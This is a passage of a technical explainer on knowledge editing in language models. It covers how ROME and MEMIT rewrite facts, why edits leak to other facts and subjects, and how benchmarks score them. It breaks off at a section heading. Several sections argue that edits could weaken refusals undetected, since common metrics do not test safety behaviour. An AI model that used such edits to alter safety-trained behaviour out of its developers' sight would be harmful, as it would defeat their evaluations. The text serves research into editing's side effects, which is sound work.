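# Side effects of knowledge editing on the safety and general behaviour of language models

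## What is knowledge editing, and what would it mean for an edit to be value-neutral?

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining the model. People usually edit a model because some of the facts it learned have become false since its training data ended. Editing methods correct such facts one at a time or by the thousand, most of them by changing a small part of the model's parameters. An open question is whether such an edit changes only the fact or also the model's behaviour, such as what it refuses, how it treats people, and whether it is honest.

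### Weights, layers and safety training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to multiply and combine the input. During training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. Nobody enters facts by hand, yet a model trained this way completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", so the weights must hold that fact somewhere. The example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME.

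Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds two contributions to it. For layer l,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies it by a second matrix. These networks make up two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *WISE*, and most editing methods aim at them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a lookup table. The vector that goes in is a key, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle. The vector that comes out is a value, which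 carries properties of that subject. (This technical "value" has nothing to do with values in the moral sense.)

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the editing task in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. They identified the obstacle that each fact is spread over many weights, and each weight can affect many facts. A fact in a transformer therefore can't be changed by overwriting a single cell, as it could be in a database.

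Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it well behaved, since it will continue harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, as readily as any other. Developers therefore train the model further on example conversations and use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This later training produces the model's safety behaviour, which consists of refusing dangerous requests and avoiding abuse. It usually adjusts the same weights that hold the facts, and the architecture has no separate part for conduct. Developers then freeze the weights, evaluate the model and release it, which is the customary order that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

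### What an edit is

The facts stored in a language model's weights go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining would fix this, but it is expensive. Training the first LLaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), and the largest models now cost far more. Plain fine-tuning, which trains the model a little more on the new fact alone, is cheap, but Zhu and colleagues found that it gave high accuracy on the changed facts and almost none on the others.

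Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May). They write an edit as (s, r, o, o*), where o* is the new object, as in (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May, Boris Johnson). An edit should change the model's response to more than one input. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer it affects. The scope here includes "Who is the UK PM?", "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", but not a question about Lionel Messi's team.

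The notation does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, and it works in only one direction. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT, that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

Editors fall into five families:

- Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that appear to hold a fact and rewrite them by direct calculation. ROME writes one fact through a rank-one change to one matrix, MEMIT writes many facts at once across several layers, and the later AlphaEdit confines each update to directions that, by its estimate, carry no existing knowledge.
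- Learned editors train a second network to do the rewriting. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) built an early one in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, takes the weight change that fine-tuning would make for a single corrected answer and turns it into a more targeted one.
- Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how far the weights may move. LoRA, a related technique, leaves the original matrices alone and trains a small correction that the model adds to them.
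- Added memory keeps the edits apart from the original weights. SERAC stores them in a list, GRACE in a codebook attached to one layer, and WISE in an edited copy of one feed-forward matrix. Each has a rule for deciding whether a query concerns an edit, and sends every other query through the original model.
- In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt, often with worked examples, and leaves the weights frozen. The examples lengthen the prompt and slow the model down, a cost that *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to reduce with specially tuned tokens.

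Researchers still use the older methods as reference points. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests ROME and MEMIT alongside AlphaEdit, MEND, WISE and GRACE on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and much of the evidence about editing comes from models of this size or smaller.

It also matters whether edits are made together or one after another. In batch editing, a single update writes many facts, and the calculation can balance them against each other. In sequential editing, updates are applied to the same model in turn, so each starts from weights that earlier updates have already changed. A developer can combine the two, for example by writing a batch every week. Because facts change over time, a deployed model needs sequential editing.

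### How researchers score an edit

Almost every paper uses the same three measures. Edit success is the share of edited facts for which the model now gives the new object. Paraphrase generalisation is the same share when the question is reworded. Locality, also called specificity, is the share of tested prompts u about unrelated facts for which the edited model f* gives the same answer as the original model f, so that f*(u) = f(u).

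Papers often use the same names for these metrics but calculate them differently. The MEND paper includes paraphrases in edit success and measures locality by how much the whole probability distribution over answers changes. The ROME paper, on its own dataset, counts an edit as successful if the new object is more probable than the true one, even if another word is more probable than both. By that lenient standard, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) scores 22% before any editing.

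Locality scores depend above all on which unrelated facts the tester picks. When Meng and colleagues applied ordinary one-layer fine-tuning to GPT-2 XL, accuracy on randomly drawn facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On neighbouring subjects, meaning other subjects for which the old object is correct, the score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Tests can miss changes in conduct even more easily. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) lists the five commonly used metrics as rewrite accuracy, rephrase accuracy, locality, portability and fluency. Portability, which *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, measures whether the consequences of an edit follow from it, and fluency measures whether the model still writes readable text. None of the five tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so a model could do well on all of them and still have stopped refusing.

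### Two datasets, one of them false by design

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) originally built ZsRE as a reading-comprehension resource for *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. The ROME paper uses a subset of 10,000 records, each containing a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. The MEMIT paper uses ZsRE to test adding correct information, but Zhu and colleagues, for example, replaced the true objects with similar wrong ones, so that a glacier in Antarctica was listed as being in Asia.

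CounterFact, the dataset released with ROME, contains 21,919 records. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) states that the target object is always false. This is deliberate, because a falsehood starts with a low probability, so any later preference for it must come from the edit. In earlier benchmarks, the model might already half favour the target answer, so a successful edit proved little. In one example, Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The edited model then described Joseph Lister as Curie's fellow physician and credited Curie with the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

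This design complicates the study of side effects. A thousand CounterFact edits change the model's weights a thousand times and also make it assert a thousand falsehoods. If the model then behaves worse, either could be the cause. Hartvigsen and colleagues raised a related objection to synthetic edits, that learning random labels differs greatly from learning natural ones, so they corrected mistakes that models had actually made. Most of the field still uses the standard sets. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the representative benchmarks.

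### A narrow write path

Knowledge editing also appeals for safety reasons. Many people expect AI systems to keep learning after release, which worries those who work on safety. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that such learning may change a model's goals and values in deployment, and that safety training would no longer have the advantage of coming last. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single static model. Knowledge editing seems to offer a way to avoid these problems. A developer would settle the model's behaviour once, test it, and afterwards update only specific facts, such as who the prime minister is, while leaving the model's values unchanged.

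The proposal assumes that facts and values are separable in a model's weights, but editing methods don't guarantee this. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, the same tool that updates who is prime minister also takes instructions such as "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive". Mitchell and colleagues used one such instruction to turn a small chatbot from hostile to favourable on vaccines. That change in attitude was requested. Edits that specify only a fact are a harder case.

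Here, an edit is value-neutral if it changes the targeted fact and what follows from it, but otherwise leaves the model's conduct as it was. Conduct includes refusals, honesty, the treatment of demographic groups and the weighing of evidence. A change in conduct is a failure only if the new fact gives no reason for it. For example, if an edit records that regulators have withdrawn a medicine, the model should stop recommending it.

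No edit will leave every output unchanged, so in practice the definition needs a tolerance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sets one for further training in general by requiring the drift in alignment to stay below a chosen threshold. For edits, the threshold has to apply to the total drift across all edits, because shifts too small to detect after one edit may add up to a large one after a thousand if they point the same way.

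An edit can fail to be value-neutral by causing general damage to the weights. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in which a single edit by an early locate-and-edit method changed less than 1% of the parameters of LLaMA-1 (7B) but reduced its performance to nearly zero on every general task tested. The safety behaviour of such a model degrades along with its other abilities. General damage should show on tasks unrelated to the edit, such as arithmetic, and should depend more on the number and size of the updates than on their content. It also makes safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that produces gibberish neither refuses a dangerous request nor fulfils it.

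Leakage is more selective. The model keeps its abilities, but another specific behaviour shifts because it shares weights with the edited fact. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London and makes the model more likely to mention Big Ben when it writes about the Louvre. That example is harmless, but *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) examines edited models for harmful leakage in the form of bias and misinformation. Leakage should vary with the subject and relation of the edit, so an average over thousands of mixed edits can hide it.

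The remaining possibility is that the content of an edit, and its conflict with the rest of what the weights encode, alters the model's behaviour elsewhere. An edited model might give the new answer when asked directly but the old one when it reasons, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls surface compliance. Many false edits might also make the model more prone to falsehood in general, by analogy with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data can lead to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. The natural control is to write true facts into one model and false facts into another, using the same method, the same number of edits and updates of similar size. General damage should then be about equal in the two models, and any effect of falsehood should appear only in the second. An experiment that uses CounterFact alone cannot make this comparison.

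## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a model's weights?

ROME and MEMIT change a fact by solving an equation rather than by further training. Meng and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for the layers where it recalls facts, then calculated a change to one matrix in those layers that makes the model give a different answer about a chosen subject. The same equation determines how much the matrix's response to every other input changes, so it can be used to predict side effects as well as the edit.

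### Causal tracing

The search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. An example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state, one for each token at each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
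3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state with its saved clean version. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the model needed.

A state's indirect effect is the rise in the correct answer's probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state at layer 15 of 48, on the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. States just before the answer necessarily had large effects too, because the model computes its answer from them. The new finding was the strong effect much earlier in the text, at the end of the subject's name.

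Meng and colleagues then traced the feed-forward and attention contributions to the hidden state separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward network had almost no effect, so a fact seems to build up over several layers. In a further test, they froze the feed-forward networks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, whereas freezing attention caused no similar loss.

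From this they inferred that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the hidden state, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The pattern behind these inferences is an average, and individual facts depart from it. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

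### The matrix as a store of keys and values

ROME edits W, the second matrix of one feed-forward network. It treats W as a lookup table that takes a key k and returns the value Wk. The columns of a matrix K are all the keys, and the columns of V are the corresponding values. ROME assumes that training found the W that minimizes the total squared error between WK and V. This has to be assumed because nobody has the list of keys and values that a real model learned.

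Keys can overlap, unlike the cells of a real table. Two keys overlap unless they are perpendicular. Keys in the smallest GPT-2 have 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 of them can be mutually perpendicular, but a model stores facts about far more subjects than that.

### The ROME update

An edit has three steps.

The first step is to find the key, k*. The researchers feed the model short texts that end in the subject's name and record the input to W at the name's last token. That input varies with the preceding words, so they average it over about twenty random openings. Words after the name cannot affect the input because these models read from left to right. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in", k* therefore represents the Space Needle in general and does not reflect that the prompt is about location.

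The next step is to find the value, v*, the layer output that would make the model give the new answer. With the weights fixed, an optimiser substitutes a vector for the layer's output and adjusts it until the model predicts, say, "Paris". Because the key stands for the whole subject, the new value will affect everything the model writes about it, not only its location. The optimiser therefore also has to keep the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. This works imperfectly. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this effect essence drift.

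The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the gap between the target output and the matrix's current output. C = KKᵀ measures how heavily the old keys use each direction of the input space. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The formula follows from a least-squares problem. The old matrix solves WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement that W′k* = v* changes this to W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. Of all the matrices that return v* for k*, W′ has the smallest total squared error on the old pairs. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It can alter every number in the matrix, but each row changes by a multiple of the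 same row vector.

The old keys are unknown, so the editor has to estimate C from a sample. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 inputs to the matrix, sampling from all tokens rather than only the names of subjects. Once C is estimated, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### Where the change leaks

The effect of an edit on any other key k′ follows directly from the formula. Multiply both the new and the old matrix by k′ and subtract:

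W′k′ − Wk′ = [(k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)] (v* − Wk*)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the intended change that k′ also receives. For k′ = k*, the share is 100%, which is the edit itself. For any other key, it is zero only if k*ᵀC⁻¹k′ = 0, meaning that the two keys are orthogonal once C has rescaled the space.

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let k* = (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, both directions carry equal weight in the sample of old keys. The denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give a numerator of 1, so each receives half of the change. Now let C = diag(9, 1), so the first direction carries nine times as much weight as the second. Then C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1), and the denominator is 10/9. The numerator is 1/9 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so they receive 10% and 90% of the change, respectively.

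| Other key k′ | Share when C is the identity | Share when C = diag(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the common direction | 50% | 10% |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | 50% | 90% |
| (1, −1), a mixture | 0% | −80% |

C redistributes the leakage among keys but can't remove it. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to k*, so their shares must add up to 100% whatever C is. The method minimises only the total squared error weighted by use, which falls from 9 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 to 9 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.9. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows equivalently that ROME's update adds the least variance to the layer's output, assuming that inputs are distributed as in the sample. The method therefore protects rare keys less well than frequent ones. The last row of the table shows that a key that looks safe because it is perpendicular to k* can still receive most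 of the change, with its sign reversed.

The edited matrix processes every token of every text, so k′ need not represent a subject. This matters for safety behaviour because Wikipedia contains few requests for dangerous help and few refusals. Directions that a model uses mainly in such conversations will therefore weigh little in C, and the formula will give them little protection. Edits could weaken refusals this way only if the keys involved also overlapped with those of the edited subjects. The original experiments could not have revealed such an effect, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) had no safety training.

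In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the share for pairs drawn from 128 CounterFact subjects, in GPT-J and models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. It was close to zero for most pairs but very large for a few. Every layer of every model had some overlap, though larger models in the same family had less. This suggests that a typical edit barely affects most unrelated subjects but may apply almost in full to a few.

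In Hu and colleagues' most striking example, the share between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky in the first layer of GPT-J was 1.00, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. The spelling of the names may explain this. GPT-J's first feed-forward network receives only the current token, before attention has brought in the rest of the name, so any two names that end in the same token have identical keys there. "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" end alike, as do "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which also had a share of 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the men's keys coincide because the facts are closely related, both men being native Russian speakers, but this fits the software pair less well, since the two products come from rival companies. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where keys reflect more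 of the name and overlap in meaning is a likelier cause of leakage. Meng and colleagues expected such leakage, and chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects because their representations lie close to that of the edited subject.

### MEMIT writes many facts at once

ROME's formula makes room for one new pair. For a batch, Meng and colleagues put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the values they want in M₁. They then look for the matrix that minimises the squared error on the old and the new pairs together. The solution is to add

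Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the old matrix W₀. R = M₁ − W₀K₁ holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs, one column per fact. C₀ plays the part of C. The term K₁K₁ᵀ records how the new keys overlap with one another, which lets the calculation balance the edits in a batch.

The editor sets the weight given to old knowledge by multiplying the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia sample by a chosen number, λ. For GPT-J, λ is 15,000, so the calculation treats the layer as if it already held 15,000 keys like those in the sample. By that count, a batch of 10,000 new facts weighs two-thirds as much as everything already stored in the layer. Raising λ preserves unrelated facts better but makes the edits less likely to succeed.

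MEMIT also drops ROME's requirement that W′k* = v*. It balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, so it writes only part of each planned change. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, calculate that part for a single edit as ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. A key that points in a direction common in the sample has a small ρ, so the edit falls well short of its target. In ZsRE, the dataset of question-and-answer facts, ρ was 49 times as large for requests at the 95th percentile as for those at the 5th. Another key k′ receives k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k′/(1 + ρ) of the planned change. Dividing this by the part that reached k* gives exactly ROME's share, so MEMIT reduces a single edit and its leakage in the same proportion and is no more selective than ROME.

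The last difference is that MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, on the principle that smaller changes to each matrix are safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. An optimiser first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. MEMIT then changes layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the required shift. Because this alters the input to every later layer, MEMIT runs the model again before changing layer 4 to supply one-fifth of what remains. It repeats this process up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. The total shift in GPT-J is limited to three-quarters of the length of the original hidden state, which is still large. Each of the six matrices also has its own keys and its own C₀, so a subject unaffected by leakage in one layer may be affected in the next.

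### What the two papers claimed

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time. The edited model preferred the new object to the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Each of the other methods tested either failed to generalise to new wordings or also changed answers about neighbouring subjects. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not appear in the automatic measure of fluency. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them on a large scale.

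Meng and colleagues developed MEMIT to make many edits at once. They used it to write 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J in a single batch and compared the result with other methods given the same facts. Fluency in the table measures how varied the generated word sequences are, and it drops when the text is repetitive.

| GPT-J | Edit success | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects | Fluency |
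|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |

ROME's scores are what choosing at random between the old and new objects would give, so the model no longer reliably recalled either. Fine-tuning had the highest edit success but left the model unable to write coherent text. MEMIT's result was an advance, and it carried over to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where edit success was 97.2%. MEMIT also worked for true facts. After a batch edit with the winners of the November 2022 American elections, GPT-J gave the right answer for every race, and for 94% when the question was reworded.

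MEMIT's 10,000 edits lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by almost ten points, a net loss of about one in nine of the neighbouring facts that GPT-J had got right. The comparison with ROME also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because MEMIT wrote its facts together and ROME wrote them one after another. The schedule alone matters a great deal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that MEMIT fails within about 2,000 edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model when the edits arrive one after another, while batch editing still works at 10,000. The 10,000-edit result is therefore a poor guide to how MEMIT would perform on a model that someone updates every week.

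### Does the edit go where the fact is?

Both papers took the success of their edits as support for causal tracing. ROME generalised best at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to where the feed-forward networks had their largest traced effect, and MEMIT did much worse when it edited late layers with weak effects. These comparisons use averages over many facts, but if tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also work for individual facts. A fact traced to layer 18 should then be harder to change at layer 6 than at layer 18.

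*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 16 to 20. ROME still changed them by editing layer 6, achieving on average 99% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability. At that layer, the traced effect had a slightly negative correlation with edit success (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the traced effect raised this only to 94.8%.

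Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The large figure for choice of layer is therefore probably due in large part to failure at the last layer, and doesn't show that one middle layer is much better than another. But the result also held when the researchers measured success on reworded prompts and on neighbouring subjects. When they designed editing tasks to resemble causal tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or forcing the model to produce it from a noisy subject, the traced effect still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

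Location may matter so little because ROME's update needs a key that distinguishes the subject and a value that steers the later layers, and neither depends on whether W held the old fact. Makelov and colleagues worked out the mechanism. The second feed-forward matrix shrinks its input, in the smallest GPT-2 from 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the input dimensions have no effect on the output. A subject can be recognisable in those dimensions even though the layer doesn't use the information. A rank-one edit can then connect it to the output, creating a pathway the model did not use before. In GPT-2 XL, they found single directions that turned "Paris" into "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", in layers where replacing the whole feed-forward activation did almost nothing.

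A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) computed the best possible edit at randomly chosen locations and found that it could change behaviour as effectively as training the full model. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a similar rank-one update installed new associations at every depth tried, including the first layer.

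Causal tracing is also unstable for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12 for the prompt "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", but at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". How well the method predicts the best layers to edit also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the correlation across layers between traced effect and edit success was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six neighbouring layers in each of its models, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

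As the traces suggested, editing works best at the last token of the subject's name, and better in feed-forward networks than in attention. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model repeated the new sentence when prompted but still called the tower a symbol of France. After the same edit with ROME, it called the tower the symbol of Rome. Tracing thus identifies which token and kind of component to edit, and perhaps a broad range of layers, but not where a particular fact is stored.

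This undermines the idea that such edits remove one fact from where it was stored and leave the rest alone. ROME often seems to add a signal that overrides the old fact, which may remain intact in other layers. An edit can still be precise, but its precision can't come from locating the fact. It depends on how distinctive the subject's key is and on what the sample used to estimate C contained. Only tests on other inputs can show how far the change has spread.

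## Which other facts change along with the edited one, and on whom do the errors fall?

An edit may change too little, so that the model states the new fact but still answers related questions as before, or too much, so that it overwrites facts that don't depend on the new one. After an edit to record Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also give a new country of residence for him, but the same date of birth. Both kinds of error make the model give unintended misinformation. If the errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others, the edit has also made the model more biased.

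### Consequences that do not follow

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit requires. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws 4,000 edits from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Half add recent facts that the models could not have learned in training. The other half replace the true object of a fact with a false one of the same type. Of these 2,000 facts, 1,000 were chosen at random and 1,000 are about subjects with widely read Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions of six kinds. The table shows the six kinds for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

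| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
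| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother |

The first four tests detect edits that change too little, and the last two detect edits that change too much. Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with up to 20 billion parameters, one edit at a time. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that relied on facts the model already knew, so a perfect editor would score 100%. The editors averaged between 38% and 66%, scoring well on aliases (never below 86.8%) and much worse on anything that required an inference. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the logical generalisation score was 53.8% for the random facts and 5.5% for the popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each of their properties.

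When an edited model misses a consequence of the edit, it mostly gives something other than the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed answers for each of three models edited with ROME, and only 20.5% to 27% were the old answer. In the rest, the model avoided the question, with words such as "unknown", or produced a wrong name or unrelated text. Many of these failures therefore look more like damage to the model's information about the subject than like an old fact that survived the edit.

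In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", worked better, beating ROME by an average of 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Newer models and editors have not reversed this order. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports RippleEdits scores on Qwen2.5-7B of 14.5% for ROME, 16.8% for AlphaEdit, 14.2% for WISE and 43.8% for retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt.

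The order of the scores is more reliable than the exact figures. RippleEdits counts an answer as correct if the expected name appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked this kind of scoring by hand and found that it tends to accept wrong answers, so the true scores may be even lower. Testing only successful edits also gives each method a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used 100 of the popular edits, of which between 18 and 99 qualified, depending on the model and method.

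### Facts that change without reason

RippleEdits also measures how much an edit damages other facts about the edited subject, such as the name of Prince's mother. Its relation-specificity questions cover facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. After a single edit, GPT-2 XL still answered 37.6% of these questions correctly with ROME, 39.1% with MEMIT and 34.4% with MEND, so about three in five correct answers were lost. The ROME paper reported a much smaller loss on the same model, under three points, because CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are all about other subjects.

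Even for other subjects, the standard test is too easy. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If the text mentioned the Louvre first, the model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts" and built a harder version of CounterFact to detect them. It puts the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", where the right answer is still French.

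Unedited GPT-J ranked the right answer above the edit's new object in 83% of the ordinary prompts. A ROME edit reduced this only to 79%, and a MEMIT edit to 82%. Putting the edited statement before each prompt lowered the unedited model's score by 20 points, to 63%, presumably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. On these longer prompts, a single ROME edit lowered the score a further 30 points, to 33%, and a single MEMIT edit lowered it a further 23 points, to 40%. Constrained fine-tuning, the weakest method by most other measures, scored 54%.

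Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the whole distribution over next words before and after the edit. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome may also become more likely to write "Vatican", and comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" would miss that change. By this measure, MEMIT's effect on GPT-J was about ten times as large with the edited statement in the prompt as without it, while fine-tuning's effect was less than twice as large.

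When the edited subject appears in the text, the edit applies in full at its name, and attention in later layers can carry the new object to a question about someone else. The leakage formula for ROME does not cover this effect, because it concerns how the edit acts at the names of other subjects. Real documents and conversations often mention several subjects together, so testing one subject at a time will underestimate the errors users see.

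Later editors have the same weakness when edits accumulate. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, wrote 3,000 CounterFact edits into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. With AlphaEdit, about 16% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. With UltraEdit, another recent method, only about 6% did, and only 36% of the edits succeeded. Yet the UltraEdit model's average score on five general tasks fell only from 62.1 to 60.8, so good general scores don't imply that the surrounding facts are unchanged. Jeong and colleagues' own method is a form of fine-tuning that penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all words other than the new answer. It preserved about 45% of the answers, the best result on this test.

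### Edits that conflict, and edits that cannot be taken back

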